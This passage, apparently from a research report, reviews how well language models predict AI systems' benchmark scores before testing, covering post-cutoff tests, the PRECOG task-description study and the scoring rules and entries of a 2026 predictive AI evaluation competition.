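Telling a model to ignore such results does not reliably work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasting questions, found that a model told to disregard what it knows does not behave like one that never knew it. A better test uses systems or benchmarks released after the model's training cutoff.

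### Systems and benchmarks released after training

Shan and colleagues ran such tests with several language models. For each model, the table shows its accuracy at ordering pairs minus the accuracy of ordering them by release date, in percentage points. Results are given separately for systems released before and after the model's training cutoff (the date when its training text ends). A negative number means ordering by release date was more accurate.

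| Language model | Training cutoff | Systems before the cutoff | Systems after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | +14 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | +16 | +8 |

The two GPT rows count each pair once, while the Claude row counts each benchmark equally and uses Epoch AI's table, so the GPT and Claude results aren't directly comparable. The counting method affects GPT-4.1's lead, which falls from 21 points before the cutoff to −4 after it when each benchmark counts equally.

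For Claude, the test covered 44 systems released after the cutoff. The prompt named the benchmark but included no sample questions. Claude's lead over release date as a predictor halved, but the regression on name features got worse by about as much. The regression can't have memorised published results, so its decline suggests that the newer systems are harder to order from their names and dates. Claude's decline is therefore only weak evidence that its earlier success came from memorised scores.

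Claude was only 3 points better than the regression on the newer systems, and the 90% interval for that difference includes zero. Its remaining lead over release date came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. Within each of these two groups, it did no better than release date. Published scores on other benchmarks did best, ordering 83% of the pairs correctly.

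Claude's advantage was even smaller on eight benchmarks released after the cutoff. The squared correlation with the true accuracies was 0.49 for Claude's estimates and 0.35 for release date, but Claude ordered only 2 percentage points more pairs correctly than release date did, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. These prompts also had no sample questions, and including them might have helped Claude judge what an unfamiliar test required.

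There is very little evidence about how accurate the estimates are for new systems. In a pilot with 13 cases, all involving systems released in June 2026 or later, Claude's RMSE was 30 points, hardly better than the 32 from always guessing 50%. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise figure, but a language model's guesses about newly released models are best treated as a rough ranking.

### Guessing from a description of the task

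A language model can also estimate how hard a task is from a written description. *Look Before You Leap* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PRECOG, a dataset of 767 results from research papers, covering 528 datasets and seven metrics, all on a 0 to 100 scale. The results are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the main challenge is predicting how scores differ between tasks and test conditions, whereas Shan and colleagues mainly studied differences between systems.

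For each result, the researchers used a language model to write a description of the task, the source of the data, the metric and the prompting method. They removed the dataset's name and any scores. One example, for the newer GPT-4.1, is a task that involves choosing between two types of numerical solver for an equation that looks harder than it is. The forecast accuracy was 32%, and the actual accuracy was 21.7%.

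| Predictor | Mean absolute error, points | Correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the results | 21.4 | – |
| Average of results with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 with a literature search | 14.0 | 0.73 |

GPT-5 reduced the error by about a third compared with guessing the average. On a subset of 140 accuracy scores, GPT-5 with search had a mean error of 12.3 points, compared with 19.6 for six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning. On BLEU and ROUGE, which compare generated text with reference texts, language models sometimes did worse than guessing the metric's average, because the true scores varied little.

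GPT-5 also gave a confidence level for each prediction, and its more confident predictions tended to be more accurate. The mean error on accuracy scores fell to 8.7 points when the researchers kept only high-confidence predictions. This helps with planning, because a benchmark builder could run small trials for the uncertain ones.

Models may have memorised results here too, because the papers date from 2023 and 2024. Searching can also reveal the answers. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's built-in web search, it made about 70% of the papers that introduced the datasets identifiable, so they built their own search tool that blocked the papers behind each result. Even with this tool, GPT-5 might remember a score or find it copied into a later paper.

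For a stricter test, the researchers collected 79 results from 52 new papers between 5 and 23 September 2025 and made predictions before search engines indexed the papers. These results covered more GPT models than the main dataset. GPT-5 with web search again had a mean error of 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. On the 23 predictions with more than 50% confidence, the mean error was 9.3 points.

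GPT-5's accuracy on the new papers suggests that its success with task descriptions doesn't depend mainly on memorised results. But when Claude ranked systems on new benchmarks, it did little better than ranking them by release date. This may be because a description contains much of what makes a task difficult, while a new system's name gives little indication of how good it is. The tests used different language models and error measures, however, so the comparison can't establish this.

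Judging single questions seems harder than judging whole tasks. Shan and colleagues asked Claude to rate the difficulty of each question on five large benchmarks. On all but one, a test of factual recall, the ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions, while Claude's estimates for systems explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems.

### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

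In the competition that led to Shan and colleagues' work, entrants combine a guess made before testing with evidence from a few answers. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, accepted it as one of 16 competitions for this year. Entrants submit a program that estimates the probability that an AI system will answer each question correctly. The program doesn't receive the names of the private benchmarks and can't search the web during scoring, but it can call approved language models.

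For each system and benchmark, the organisers at Stanford AIMS Lab randomly split the questions into two halves and reserve one for scoring. Questions from the other half arrive one at a time, and for each the program must either reveal whether the system answered correctly or skip the question for good. It can reveal at most 31 results.

The organisers measure the Brier score after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 revealed answers. Here it has only one squared difference per answer, between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 or 0). The final score is

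0.1B₀ + 0.2B₁ + 0.2B₃ + 0.2B₇ + 0.2B₁₅ + 0.1B₃₁

where B₃, for example, is the Brier score after three answers. Half the weight falls on predictions made with at most three answers, which rewards a good initial guess. The organisers average these scores over all pairs of systems and benchmarks.

Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Even knowing a system's exact accuracy may improve this only slightly. If a system gets 70% of questions right, predicting 70% for every question gives 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Doing better requires predictions that are higher for questions that are easier for that system.

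Shan and colleagues start with Claude's estimate, q, and move it a quarter of the way towards 50% to get m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5). They then give m the same weight as four graded answers:

predicted accuracy = (correct answers + 4m) / (revealed answers + 4)

If Claude estimates 80%, m is 72.5%. If the system then gets only one of three questions right, the prediction falls to 56%. If it gets 20 of 31 right, the prediction is 65%, close to the observed 64.5%. The full program also uses other systems' answers, results on similar questions and Claude's difficulty ratings.

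In 90 simulated runs, adding Claude's estimate reduced the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.221 before any answers were available, and the overall Brier score from 0.201 to 0.194. The benefit mostly disappeared after about seven answers. The researchers had used these benchmarks during development, so the gains may be overstated. On eight benchmarks they had not used, the estimate improved the overall Brier score on five and worsened it on three, with no measurable difference on average.

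The competition's trial runs were a better test because their benchmarks were hidden. Across five runs with 39 different cases, predictions made before any answers were available had a Brier score of 0.199, about a fifth lower than guessing 50% every time. They reduced the error in 33 of the cases.

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival entry that uses no language model. It starts from a system's average accuracy on public benchmarks, or from the overall average of about 51% if no suitable average is available for that system, and gives this starting value the weight of only two answers. The program is under 8 kilobytes and scored 0.188 in its single online run.

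However, the public averages did not help. On 79 public cases, Ergun and colleagues scored 0.2003 with them and 0.1996 when they started every system at 50%. They had only the overall average for 46 of these cases, so this was a limited test of whether knowing a system's past results helps. The result agrees with Shan and colleagues' finding that a system's average on other benchmarks predicted its result on a new one no better than a 50% guess, probably because the average gives no information about how hard the new benchmark is.

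Trial scores can't show which entry is better, because each run draws different cases. The final version of Shan and colleagues' program scored 0.130, 0.164 and 0.181 in three runs. That range is larger than the gain from Claude's estimate in the simulations. Early versions without the estimate scored between 0.158 and 0.170.

The final assessment uses the same hidden test set for every team, and the organisers will also rerun the programs and grade the technical reports. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) gives the original plan to announce winners in September, but AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* gives a later submission deadline of 20 November 2026. No final ranking appears to be public as of early December.
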